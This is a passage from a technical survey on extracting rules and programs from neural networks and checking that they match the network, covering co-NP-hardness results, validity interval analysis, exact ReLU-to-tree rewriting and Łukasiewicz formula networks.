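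Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may use only those. A tester can also detect this kind of error from input-output pairs, by comparing predictions for two people with the same age and record but different race. If the original model ignores race, it gives both people the same prediction, so a rule that gives them different predictions must be wrong about at least one. Ordinary samples contain few such pairs when the features are strongly correlated, so the rule can still score well. Rudin proposes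 calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A summary is still enough for some purposes. Bastani and colleagues want a data scientist to inspect the tree, notice something suspicious and investigate. Their tree for diabetes risk rated certain older patients with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor and received advice. The researchers checked and found the effect in both the random forest and the data. With such a check, the only harm from an added behaviour is some wasted effort. They also took four of the questions they had put to users about the diabetes model and compared the answers with the forest's behaviour. The tree's answers matched the forest on all four questions, and those from a rival list of rules matched on three.

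The tolerable error depends on how many inputs the conclusion covers. If the program and the network disagree on at most 0.3% of inputs from some distribution, then how often the program gives a certain answer on that distribution is within 0.3 percentage points of how often the network does. But the disagreements could all fall in one group of inputs. The program could then be wrong about 30% of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs, or all of a group that makes up 0.3%. To check a particular group, a tester can draw 1,000 new inputs from it. If the program and the network agree on all of them, the bound for that group also falls to 0.3%.

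## How hard the check is in theory

Sampling cannot rule out every disagreement between a network and its extracted program. That takes a proof about all inputs, and complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the network and the program. Wurm found that, for several kinds of extracted rule, nearly all the checks are hard in the worst case. He also proved a theorem that does not apply to all programs, although it seems to make exact rules impossible for almost every network.

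### The rules and the questions

Wurm sorts rules by what their conditions on the input and their conclusions about the output may contain:

| Type | What it may contain | Example that is true of relu(2a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Bounds on single inputs and single outputs | If a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 0, the output is at least 2 |
| Oblique | Bounds on weighted sums | If 2a + b ≤ 0, the output is 0 |
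| M-of-N | A count of how many listed conditions hold | If at least two of a ≥ 1, b ≥ 0 and 2a + b ≥ 2 hold, the output is at least 2 |
| Monotonicity | A comparison between two inputs | Raising a or b never lowers the output |

Every propositional rule is also an oblique rule, and every oblique rule is also an M-of-N rule. An ordinary decision tree yields propositional conditions, while TREPAN's trees can yield M-of-N conditions. Wurm uses monotonicity rules to make "fuzzy" rules precise. A statement such as "if the first input is big, the output is big" is too vague to be true or false, so he replaces it with a claim about how the output changes when the input grows.

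Wurm then asks whether each rule holds of the network, and whether the rules together are consistent and exhaustive. Rules are *consistent* if at least one network could obey them all, and *exhaustive* if they permit at most one output for every input. The single rule "if x ≤ 0, output 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because both the ReLU and the function that is always 0 obey it. Adding "if x ≥ 0, output 0" makes the set exhaustive. Adding "if x is between −1 and 1, output 1" instead makes it inconsistent, because the output at 0 would have to be both 0 and 1.

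These questions correspond closely to soundness and completeness. Read the rules as constraints. If every rule holds of the network $N$, the pair $(x, N(x))$ is in $R_P$ for every $x$, which is soundness. If the rules are also exhaustive, no other output is possible at $x$, so $R_P = R_N$ and the rules are complete as well. If they hold but are not exhaustive, then at some input they permit a second output, which is an added behaviour. Once someone has proved that all the rules hold, whether they add behaviour is therefore a question about the rules alone, and the network no longer comes into it. (Monotonicity rules don't fit this scheme, because they compare two inputs and so cannot classify a single pair as permitted or forbidden.)

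### Why proving a rule is hard

One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm that a rule has no counterexamples. The class co-NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A question is co-NP-complete if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates quickly into it. A fast general method for one co-NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in the class, and nobody has found one. Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for every type in the table.

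For the easy half of the proof, Wurm's evidence is a record of which ReLUs are on and which of the rule's inequalities hold, because a counterexample itself is a list of real numbers that might take too many digits to write down. Given that record, everything left is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a matching input or shows that there is none. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, had already noticed that an influential earlier proof by Katz and colleagues overlooked that the numbers might need too many digits. The hard half of that proof was also flawed, because a component meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1 accepted everything in between as well. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves.

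To prove hardness, Wurm starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Wurm turns the formula into a network using a function f that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower numbers to 0 and reduces higher ones to 1. A few ReLUs are enough to compute f.

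1. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. Values above one half stand for true and values below it for false.
2. Two units compute $f(2x_i - 1)$ for the variable and $f(1 - 2x_i)$ for its negation. At most one of them is above 0.
3. For each clause, a unit adds the values of the three literals and applies f.
4. The output unit adds the values of all $q$ clauses, subtracts $q - 1$ and applies a ReLU. The output is 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

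The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 when given that assignment as zeros and ones, so the rule fails. If no assignment satisfies it, then rounding any input to zeros and ones leaves some clause with three false literals. That clause has the value 0, the others add up to at most $q - 1$, and the output is 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

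For example, the input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and the clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At (0.7, 0.4, 0.5), the clauses have the values 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to less than 1, so the output is 0.

Simplifying the extracted program doesn't remove the difficulty. The same network outputs 0 everywhere when nothing satisfies the formula, and otherwise outputs 1 somewhere. The one-line program "always output 0" therefore adds behaviour exactly when the formula has a solution. Sampling would not help much, because with 30 variables and one satisfying assignment, the network outputs 0 on all but a billionth of the input cube.

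### Restrictions that do not make it easier

The construction uses several layers, but Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In deeper networks, it stays hard even if every weight and constant is one of three values: zero, some positive number and some negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) adds that with a single hidden layer and a single output, the problem is hard whatever region the condition covers, provided that the region contains a small ball.

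Wurm proves the same for Boolean networks, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Here the difficulty can lie entirely in the rule, because a rule that has a complicated condition and an impossible conclusion holds only if no input meets the condition, whatever the network does. To check a monotonicity rule, he places two copies of the network side by side, gives them separate inputs and compares their outputs, which turns the rule into an oblique rule about the double network.

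| Question | Propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules hold of the network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Are they consistent? | co-NP-hard | Always |
| Are they exhaustive? | co-NP-hard | Never |

The entries for monotonicity are trivial because every constant function obeys every monotonicity rule. "Co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and Wurm does not prove that consistency and exhaustiveness are themselves in co-NP. An input with two permitted outputs seems to be enough to show that exhaustiveness fails. Consistency looks harder because checking it means determining whether some network exists, and Wurm leaves open how large that network might have to be.

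A simplified version of his argument for exhaustiveness uses a single rule, "if the rounded input does not satisfy the formula, output 0". This rule fixes the output everywhere if nothing satisfies the formula, but otherwise leaves it undetermined for inputs that round to a solution. Decision trees and rule lists with a default are exhaustive by design, so the only difficulty is checking their answers against the network.

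### A theorem that seems to rule out exact rules

Wurm's Theorem 4 shows that if a ReLU network obeys a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, the network computes a constant function.

Each rule's condition is true on part of the input space and false on the rest, so $k$ rules divide the space into at most $2^k$ cells. The same rules apply at every point in a cell, and because their conclusions mention only the output, they permit the same outputs throughout the cell. If the network outputs 1 at one point in a cell and 2 at another, the rules must permit each output where it occurs, and therefore everywhere in the cell, so they are not exhaustive. If the rules are exhaustive, then, the network must be constant on each cell and can have only finitely many output values. Because a ReLU network's output is continuous, it must then have the same value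 everywhere.

Wurm's proof still holds when continuity is taken into account. Continuity can settle some outputs that the rules leave open. If the rules fix the output everywhere except at a single point, for example, a continuous function has only one possible value there. To show that this is not enough in general, Wurm picks a small box inside a cell where the network's output varies, and builds a second ReLU network that shifts each input in the box slightly before applying the original. The second network differs from the first inside the box, but it produces only outputs that the first also produces there, so it obeys the same rules.

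On the unit square, where a and b run from 0 to 1, relu(2a + b) equals 2a + b and varies from 0 to 3. If we divide the square into a grid of 400 by 200 rectangles and write a propositional rule for each, giving the lowest and highest output in that rectangle, we need 80,000 rules, and at every point they still permit a range of outputs 0.01 wide. Oblique rules can achieve the same precision with only 300 diagonal strips, because the strips can run parallel to the lines on which 2a + b is constant. More strips would narrow the range further, but any finite number leaves some width, and every value in the range except the network's own is an added behaviour.

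If we count outputs within 0.01 of each other as equal, the 300 rules add no behaviour on the unit square. Finitely many cells are not enough for the whole plane. The network's output grows without limit there, so it must be unbounded on at least one cell, and no rule can confine it to a narrow range on that cell.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies directly to a regression tree, in which every leaf holds a fixed number. Such a tree must add behaviour that the original network does not have, if that network is a ReLU network that isn't constant. But the theorem doesn't cover many other extracted programs.

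Class labels are one exception, because a label changes abruptly where a score would change gradually. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proves that each on-off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to a convex region with flat sides, on which every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that receive a given label therefore form finitely many flat-sided convex regions, which finitely many oblique rules can describe exactly. For example, if a classifier chooses class 1 when relu(2a + b) > 1 and class 0 otherwise, two rules suffice: "if 2a + b > 1, class 1" and "if 2a + b ≤ 1, class 0".

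Propositional rules still cannot follow that slanted boundary exactly. Thrun described a similar limit in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, using a network that modelled a robot arm. Each of his rules labelled a box of joint positions as safe or unsafe. The first 10,000 rules covered 84.4% of the space, and he noted that no finite number would cover all of it, because the boundary between safe and unsafe was curved.

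Wurm's result also does not apply to programs whose conclusions mention the input. The rule "if 2a + b ≥ 0, output 2a + b" is not a rule in Wurm's sense, because its conclusion depends on a and b. Together with "otherwise output 0", it matches the network exactly on the whole plane. The result of Gopinath and colleagues implies that every ReLU network has an exact program of this kind, with one line for each on-off pattern that can occur. The obstacle is the number of lines, which can grow quickly with the number of inputs. A network with a single hidden layer of 50 ReLUs has at most 1,276 patterns with two inputs, but may have about 13 billion with ten.

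The theorem also assumes a domain without gaps, so it does not rule out an exact table for a few declared inputs. Every input on a computer comes from a finite set, but two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion combinations, which is too many to list in a table.

The theorem therefore rules out a finite list of rules that gives the exact value of a continuously varying output without referring to the input. It still allows an exact program for a classifier, or an exact program in ordinary code.

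### Was this the first attempt?

Extracted rules had been verified before Wurm's paper, although he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted it. Three decades earlier, Thrun's method proved each rule correct before accepting it. Gopinath and colleagues used a solver to prove rules they had extracted. The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) can also optionally prove its rules. Wurm cites none of this work.

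Wurm's basic hardness result is not entirely new either. A rule fails if some input meets its condition but leads to an output that violates its conclusion. Sälzer and Lange's reachability problem is to decide whether an input of one specified kind can lead to an output of another, so for simple conditions, a rule fails exactly when the corresponding violating output is reachable. Wurm's contribution is to extend the result to the types of rule that extraction methods produce, and to treat exhaustiveness as a separate question. Exhaustiveness matters more here because the earlier proofs concerned individual rules, and a set of true rules may still permit much that the network never does.

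### The same difficulty with decision trees

The check is just as hard for a model made entirely of readable parts, so the opacity of neural networks does not explain the difficulty. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, study ensembles of decision trees that vote, and look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, and that even verifying whether a given tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard.

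Their proof also starts from 3SAT. For a formula with $k$ clauses, they build $k$ trees, one per clause. Each tree asks about the clause's three variables and votes "false" only for the one combination out of eight that makes the clause false. They add $k - 1$ trees that always vote "false". "True" wins the vote only if all $k$ clause trees choose it, which requires an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. A tree with a single leaf marked "false" therefore matches the ensemble exactly when no such assignment exists. (In the terms used above, this makes the check co-NP-hard. Many writers use "NP-hard" for both.)

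Even so, Vidal and colleagues found provably smallest trees for ensembles built from six real datasets. Each ensemble had ten trees with at most three levels of questions. When they minimised the number of leaves, the average time ranged from about a hundredth of a second for a pulsar dataset to 23 minutes for a breast cancer dataset. The breast cancer ensembles had 61 leaves on average, and the smallest equivalent trees had 890. The ensembles were of similar size across the datasets, so size alone did not predict the difficulty well.

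### What this implies for a particular network

Co-NP-completeness limits methods that have to work on every network. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no checker can always be correct, always finish and always be fast. (For some questions about recurrent networks, which can process inputs of any length, no general method exists even without a time limit.)

The same reasoning limits extraction. Suppose a method could quickly turn any ReLU network into a decision tree that matches it exactly. We could apply the method to Wurm's 3SAT network, then use linear programming to check each leaf for an input that gives an output above 0. That would solve 3SAT quickly. A method that guarantees an exact tree must therefore be slow on some networks, perhaps because the tree is enormous, or work only on restricted kinds of networks.

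The theory, though, gives no minimum time for checking one particular rule against a single network, and Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. They report that the best solvers for one common type of optimisation problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and better hardware.

Some limits on the network guarantee a fast check. Sälzer and Lange show that limiting the number of ReLUs to a fixed bound is enough, since a computer can then try every on-off pattern. Fixing the number of inputs and layers also helps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider networks with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and $n$ hidden ReLUs. Going through all the linear regions takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ time, a fixed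 power of $n$ if $d$ and $\ell$ are fixed. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in general, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. The check could therefore be feasible for a controller with five sensor readings but infeasible for an image classifier with thousands of pixels.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that hard cases need not depend on artificially precise weights, which training would never produce. The paper analyses networks with a little random noise added to every weight. In Wurm's construction, the output reaches either 1 or 0 however many clauses there are, so noise in a large network could make the two cases hard to tell apart. Soltanalian built a network in which the difference grows in proportion to the number of clauses, while the combined effect of the noise grows more slowly. With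 noise of about 0.0005 per weight, the correct answer to the check almost always stays the same. Therefore, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The starting networks are still contrived, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to check.

For trained networks, evidence of how hard the check is has to come from running it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their scoring reflects this, as a tool loses no points for running out of time but loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer as it gains for a correct one. Gopinath and colleagues worked with an aircraft collision-avoidance network of 300 ReLUs, which has $2^{300}$ conceivable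 on-off patterns. They proved 3,600 extracted rules in about a minute each on average, but failed to prove others about the same network within 12 hours.

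## Extraction methods that are exact or sound by construction

Some extraction methods guarantee by construction that the program adds no behaviour, so the finished program does not need to be checked. Some of these methods accept a rule only after proving that it holds for the network. Others rewrite the network, step by step, into a program that computes the same function. The worst-case results still apply, so each method gives up some coverage, brevity, speed or freedom to train the network in the usual way.

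### Proving a rule by refuting its opposite

Thrun's validity interval analysis keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit in the network. To test the rule "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", it assumes that some input in the box gives an output on the wrong side of the class threshold. It then tightens the bounds.

1. Going forward, linear programming finds the lowest and highest weighted sum that each unit can receive, given the bounds on the layer before it.
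2. Going backward, the bounds on a layer narrow the range of the units that feed it.
3. The two steps repeat across all the layers, and the bounds can only shrink. If they contradict each other, no input fits the assumption, so the rule holds at every point of the box.

Linear programming cannot handle a sigmoid, but the sigmoid always increases, so a bound on a unit's output translates into a bound on the weighted sum of its inputs.

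Suppose a network computes relu(2a + b) and assigns class 1 when the output is above 1. The candidate rule is "if a is between 0.5 and 1 and b is between 0.2 and 1, class 1". A counterexample would need 2a + b to be at most 1, but its lowest value in these ranges is 1.2, so the rule is true. If we lower the limit on a to 0.3, the lowest value is 0.8, so a counterexample is no longer ruled out. The backward step then uses the requirement that 2a + b be at most 1 to narrow a to between 0.3 and 0.4 and b to between 0.2 and 0.4. Any counterexample must lie in these narrower ranges, and (0.3, 0.2) is one.

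The analysis can also fail to prove a true rule because, as Thrun notes, it treats the layers separately. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, between 0 and 1, and three hidden ReLUs with the values a, b and 1 − (a + b)/2. The output is the sum of the first two and twice the third, so it is always 2. The analysis can't prove that the output stays below 2.5, because it keeps a separate range for each unit. All three ranges still reach 1, which would give an output of 4, even though the third unit is 0 when the first two are 1.

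This kind of failure only reduces coverage. The bounds include everything the network does, like Albarghouthi's boxes around the sigmoid, so a proof based on them also holds for the network. The accepted rules, read as a partial program, add no behaviour that the network lacks.

The candidates can come from anywhere. Thrun mentions taking them from a decision-tree learner, or starting with "everything is in C" and splitting each box that fails. In the robot-arm experiment, he started from single joint configurations and enlarged the box for as long as the proof succeeded. One configuration grew into a rule with only two conditions, upper limits of 90.5° on the second joint and 27.3° on the third, which covered 17.1% of all configurations. The first 10 rules together covered 30.2%. Later rules were much smaller, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe. (Thrun also writes that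 11 rules are enough for over half the space, which doesn't fit his own table, where the first 100 cover 47.8%.)

### Ordering the inputs

If all the inputs are yes-or-no, a method could query the network on every combination and write a rule for each one that produces a "yes". That takes 2ⁿ queries for n inputs (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006, *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*). *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) reduces the search by defining a partial order on the input combinations.

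A small example shows why an order helps. Suppose a network answers "yes" when 2a + b + c is at least 2, and each input is 0 or 1. One combination ranks above another if it has the same inputs switched on and at least one more. No weight is negative, so switching on another input can never turn a "yes" into a "no". The search can then start from the bottom:

1. (0, 0, 0) gives "no".
2. (1, 0, 0) gives "yes", so the three combinations above it must give "yes" too. The search skips them and writes "if a, yes".
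3. (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give "no".
4. (0, 1, 1) gives "yes", and the search writes "if b and c, yes".

Five queries settle all eight combinations, and two short rules replace the five that a full listing would need.

Garcez and colleagues prove that their extraction is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. They use the terms as logicians do, so soundness rules out added behaviour and completeness rules out missed behaviour. Mayer-Eichberger notes that the result depends on the structure of the weights. This fits the example, where the shortcut works only if each input always pushes the output in the same direction.

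A network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of a and b is on breaks this condition, since switching on b can turn a "yes" into a "no". But its subnetworks may still behave regularly. For example, one hidden unit could come on when at least one input is on, and another when both are. The output would then be "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Garcez and colleagues extract rules from such subnetworks and combine them.

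Combining the rules for individual units can introduce errors. If the rule for the second hidden unit were missing, the condition "the second is not on" would hold at (1, 1), and the program would wrongly derive "yes". Sigmoid units can also be partly on, so a rule that is safe for every value such a unit might take may miss some of the network's real behaviour.

Garcez and colleagues write that their way of combining the rules preserves soundness. In an earlier technical report with the same main title, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) write that they had to drop completeness. Mayer-Eichberger instead writes that the method loses both properties on arbitrary networks. He may mean that it no longer has both together, since Garcez and colleagues claim to have proved soundness for the general case. His own method is for networks of threshold units, which are always fully on or fully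 off, and it aims to be both sound and complete on them.

Rules that are sound but incomplete can still add behaviour. If the rules for the first example lacked "if b and c, yes", they would derive nothing at (0, 1, 1). If we count only derived facts, as Morris and colleagues do, this is a missed behaviour. But logic programs commonly treat whatever they cannot derive as false. Such a program would answer "no" where the network answers "yes", which is an added behaviour. Soundness in the logicians' sense therefore guarantees only that the program's "yes" answers match the network's.

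Morris and colleagues use a similar ordering argument for their fact-predicting networks. The signs of the weights show that some output channels never decrease when facts are added to the input. To check a rule for such a channel, they run the network on the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's conditions, one for each way of filling its variables from a fixed set of names. If the network predicts the rule's conclusion every time, it will still do so when more facts are added to those datasets. Channels without this property may or may not have sound rules.

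### What simplification costs

Garcez and colleagues also shorten the extracted list with simplification rules. Some simplifications never change the output, such as deleting a rule that a more general rule already covers, as Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler note in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. For example, "if a and b, yes" can be deleted if the list contains "if a, yes". They prove that when no rule contains "not", exactly one list without such redundancy gives the network's answers, and this list is also the shortest. When rules can contain "not", there can be several such lists.

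Even the shortest list of rules may be very long. For example, if a network answers "yes" when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on, every set of 10 inputs needs its own rule, which makes 184,756 rules. The ordering doesn't help much, because the search still has to query all 352,716 combinations with 9 or 10 inputs on, out of 1,048,576 in total. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey, says that combinatorial approaches like that of Garcez and colleagues do not scale well to current networks.

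An M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of these 20", replaces the whole list without changing any output. Other functions don't fit this form. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives the example of a single unit that computes "a, or both b and c", the same function as in the search above. The nearest M-of-N rules are wrong on some inputs. For example, "at least two of a, b and c" gives "no" at (1, 0, 0), where the network gives "yes". Whether a simplification adds behaviour therefore depends on both the network and the form of the rule.

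### Rewriting a ReLU network as a tree

A ReLU network needs no search for rules. Because it is linear on each on-off pattern, we can turn it into a decision tree that asks about one ReLU at a time. For relu(relu(2a + b) − 1), the tree works like this:

1. Ask whether 2a + b is above 0. If not, the inner ReLU outputs 0, the outer one receives −1, and the answer is 0.
2. If it is, ask whether 2a + b − 1 is above 0. If so, the answer is 2a + b − 1, and otherwise it is 0.

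Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but the tree has only three leaves because the outer ReLU cannot be on when the inner one is off. In larger networks, linear programming can find and remove such impossible branches. Over the real numbers, the tree neither adds nor misses any of the network's behaviour, though rounding on a computer can still cause small differences. Wurm's theorem about finite rule sets doesn't rule out this exact match, because the tree's leaves contain formulas that refer to the input.

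Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of ways to combine networks with trees, describe the opposite conversion, from an ordinary decision tree to a three-layer network. Units in the first layer carry out the tree's tests. Each unit in the second layer represents a leaf and checks that all the conditions on the path to it hold. The third layer groups the leaves by class.

The number of leaves depends heavily on the number of inputs. A hidden layer of 20 ReLUs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 on-off patterns. With two inputs, though, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 20 lines can't cut a plane into a million pieces. The first line makes two regions. Each new line crosses the earlier ones at most once each, so the k-th line has at most k segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The maximum is

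$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211.$$

For $n$ ReLUs in one layer and $d$ inputs, the maximum is $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$. With 20 ReLUs it grows as follows:

| Inputs | Most regions possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

Depth can multiply the number of regions, because the second layer's ReLUs switch along straight lines inside each region of the first. A network with two inputs and two layers of 20 ReLUs each therefore has at most 211 × 211 = 44,521 regions, while one with a single layer of 40 has at most 821. A trained network may have far fewer, but in some networks the number does grow exponentially with depth. For example, the function 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½) takes two ReLUs and folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, then stretches it back to full length. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 ReLUs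 and divides the interval into 1,024 linear pieces, compared with at most 21 for 20 ReLUs in one layer.

### Boolean circuits

A binarized network has weights and unit values restricted to two levels, usually −1 and 1. If its inputs are also binary, the network computes a Boolean function. Wurm calls it folklore that Boolean networks translate efficiently into Boolean circuits and back. Such a circuit is exact and reasonably small, but it is about as hard to read as the network, and checking whether it matches a simpler program remains hard.

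A compiler can then turn the circuit into a decision diagram, which is a decision tree whose branches share a node wherever the rest of the computation is the same. For "at least 10 of 20 inputs are on", the diagram tests the inputs one by one, and branches share a node when they have had the same number of inputs on and the same number off. The answer is undecided while fewer than 10 have been on and fewer than 11 off, so the diagram needs 10 × 11 = 110 decision nodes. Without sharing, the tree has 352,716 leaves.

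Suppose the network and the extracted program are both compiled into decision diagrams that test the inputs in the same order, with all shareable parts merged. They then compute the same function only if the diagrams are identical. A computer can also count exactly how many inputs they disagree on, which sampling could only estimate. The compilation is the difficult step, because combining the diagrams of many hidden units can multiply their sizes, and some functions have no small diagram in any order.

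The diagram is exact only for the binarized network. If an engineer trains an ordinary network and then rounds its weights, the rounding may change some answers. The diagram reproduces those changes, which are added behaviours relative to the ordinary network.

### Networks trained to be formulas

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) makes the rounding part of training. The aim is for the finished network to already be a logical formula. Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1). These are the ordinary connectives when x and y are 0 or 1, but when both are 0.5, "x and y" is 0.

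Each unit in the network adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose p of a unit's weights are 1, n are −1 and the rest are 0. If the constant is 1 − p, the unit computes exactly the "and" of the inputs with nonzero weights, with those of weight −1 negated. If the constant is n, it computes the "or" of the same terms. When every unit meets one of these conditions, the extracted formula neither adds nor omits any behaviour.

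Integer weights alone don't ensure this. A unit that clips x + y + z − 1 meets neither condition. On inputs of 0 and 1, it computes "at least two of the three". Leandro's procedure tries every way of splitting such a unit into two-input units and keeps the closest. Here, each candidate formula is wrong on one of the eight input combinations. For example, "(x and y) or z" is wrong when only z is 1.

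Leandro measures the gap by λ = exp(−MAE), where MAE is the mean absolute error over a grid of inputs. In the example, the MAE is 1/8 and λ is about 0.88. A λ of 1 means that the formula and the unit agree at every grid point, though they may still differ between those points. The scale also somewhat overstates accuracy. Because no error can exceed 1, a formula that is completely wrong on every input still scores 0.37. With 20 binary inputs, a formula with a λ of 0.99 can be wrong on about 10,500 input combinations. Leandro calls the approximation bounded and measurable, but the procedure computes λ for one unit at a time, and errors in one layer can grow in the next.

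The missing exactness is partly due to the procedure. Leandro cites McNaughton's theorem that every continuous piecewise linear function with integer coefficients and values between 0 and 1 has an exact Łukasiewicz formula. Every network of these units with integer weights and constants computes such a function, so it has an exact formula, but that formula may be longer than any the splitting procedure considers.

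Leandro highlights an exact example from MONK-3, one of three small artificial tasks with known answers. The formula is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one yes-or-no feature, and it classifies 97.2% of the test examples correctly. It matches the network exactly only if the domain is declared to be zeros and ones. The network computes "not (y and y)", where y is the "or" of the two features, and Leandro simplifies "y and y" to y. At y = 0.5, the network outputs 1 but the simplified formula gives 0.5.

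Leandro compares three ways of pushing the weights to integers. One uses a second-order training method, Levenberg–Marquardt, together with shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. The units that merge the two are always an exact "and" or "or" once their constant is −1 or 0, but the layers in between may still need approximating. Another rounds the weights during every forward pass, and a third penalises values that aren't −1, 0 or 1. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

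| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Rounding | Penalties | Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | No formula | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

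These figures are low. Leandro doesn't train unconstrained networks for comparison, so how much the constraints hurt performance can't be measured directly, but there are signs that the effect is large. Thrun reports that validity interval analysis recovered compact target concepts for the MONK problems from ordinary networks whose weights were already published, so those networks must have learned the concepts. Leandro also trained networks on the truth tables of two known Łukasiewicz formulas, for which an exact network exists. Training with Levenberg–Marquardt recovered one formula in 1 of 10 runs and the other in 5.

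The best result on real data is a heart-disease formula that uses 5 of 22 features and reaches 85.0% accuracy. The method with penalties produced it, but not in any of the ten runs in the table, which all scored 60.0%. Leandro says that only the MONK-3 formula was extracted without approximation, yet the weights printed for the heart-disease formula also meet the exactness conditions. Methods like this can produce a readable, exact program, but on this evidence the network it describes will often be a poor classifier.

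### Exact programs that are too large to read

Lehmann and colleagues say that the rules from a full listing are usually as hard to understand as the network. Odense describes the exact encoding of a finite network as a "giant lookup table" and doubts that making one is useful. He separates the error from limiting a program's complexity, which he argues is a property of the network, from the error from the search or the form of the rules. In his experiments with deep networks, M-of-N rules were generally both simple and accurate only for the final layer.

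A network may have a readable exact program even if another exact program for it is very large. The network that counts to 10 can be described exactly by a list of 184,756 rules, a tree with 352,716 leaves, a diagram with 110 nodes or a single line. But finding a readable program requires someone to think of a suitable language to write it in, and there may not be one. Thrun suspected this when he wrote that neural networks are "their own best description".

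A computer can still use a large exact program. For example, it can run linear programming on each leaf of a ReLU network's tree to find every region where the output exceeds some limit. A person can also read a single leaf, whose formula gives the network's output throughout a region that usually contains infinitely many inputs, whereas running the network once gives the output for only one input. But if the network has thousands of inputs, every test on the way to the leaf has thousands of weights, so the reader is again looking at raw numbers.

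People cannot use a program to understand the network as a whole if they cannot read it, however exact it is. The safest way to shorten it is to delete rules and give no answer for inputs that the remaining rules don't cover. Lal and Mithal's short lists added behaviour because they gave a default answer for such inputs. Thrun's first ten rules cover only 30.2% of the robot arm's configurations, but they match the network wherever they apply, and a reader can see which configurations they leave out. However, the omitted configurations are concentrated near the class boundary, where a small change in the arm's position decides whether it hits the table.

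## Checking an extracted program with a solver

A solver can search for a disagreement without trying the inputs one at a time. The tester writes the network $N$ and the extracted program $P$ as formulas over the same input variables, adds the conditions that define the declared domain $D$, and asks for an input on which the outputs differ:

$$\exists x \in D : P(x) \neq N(x).$$

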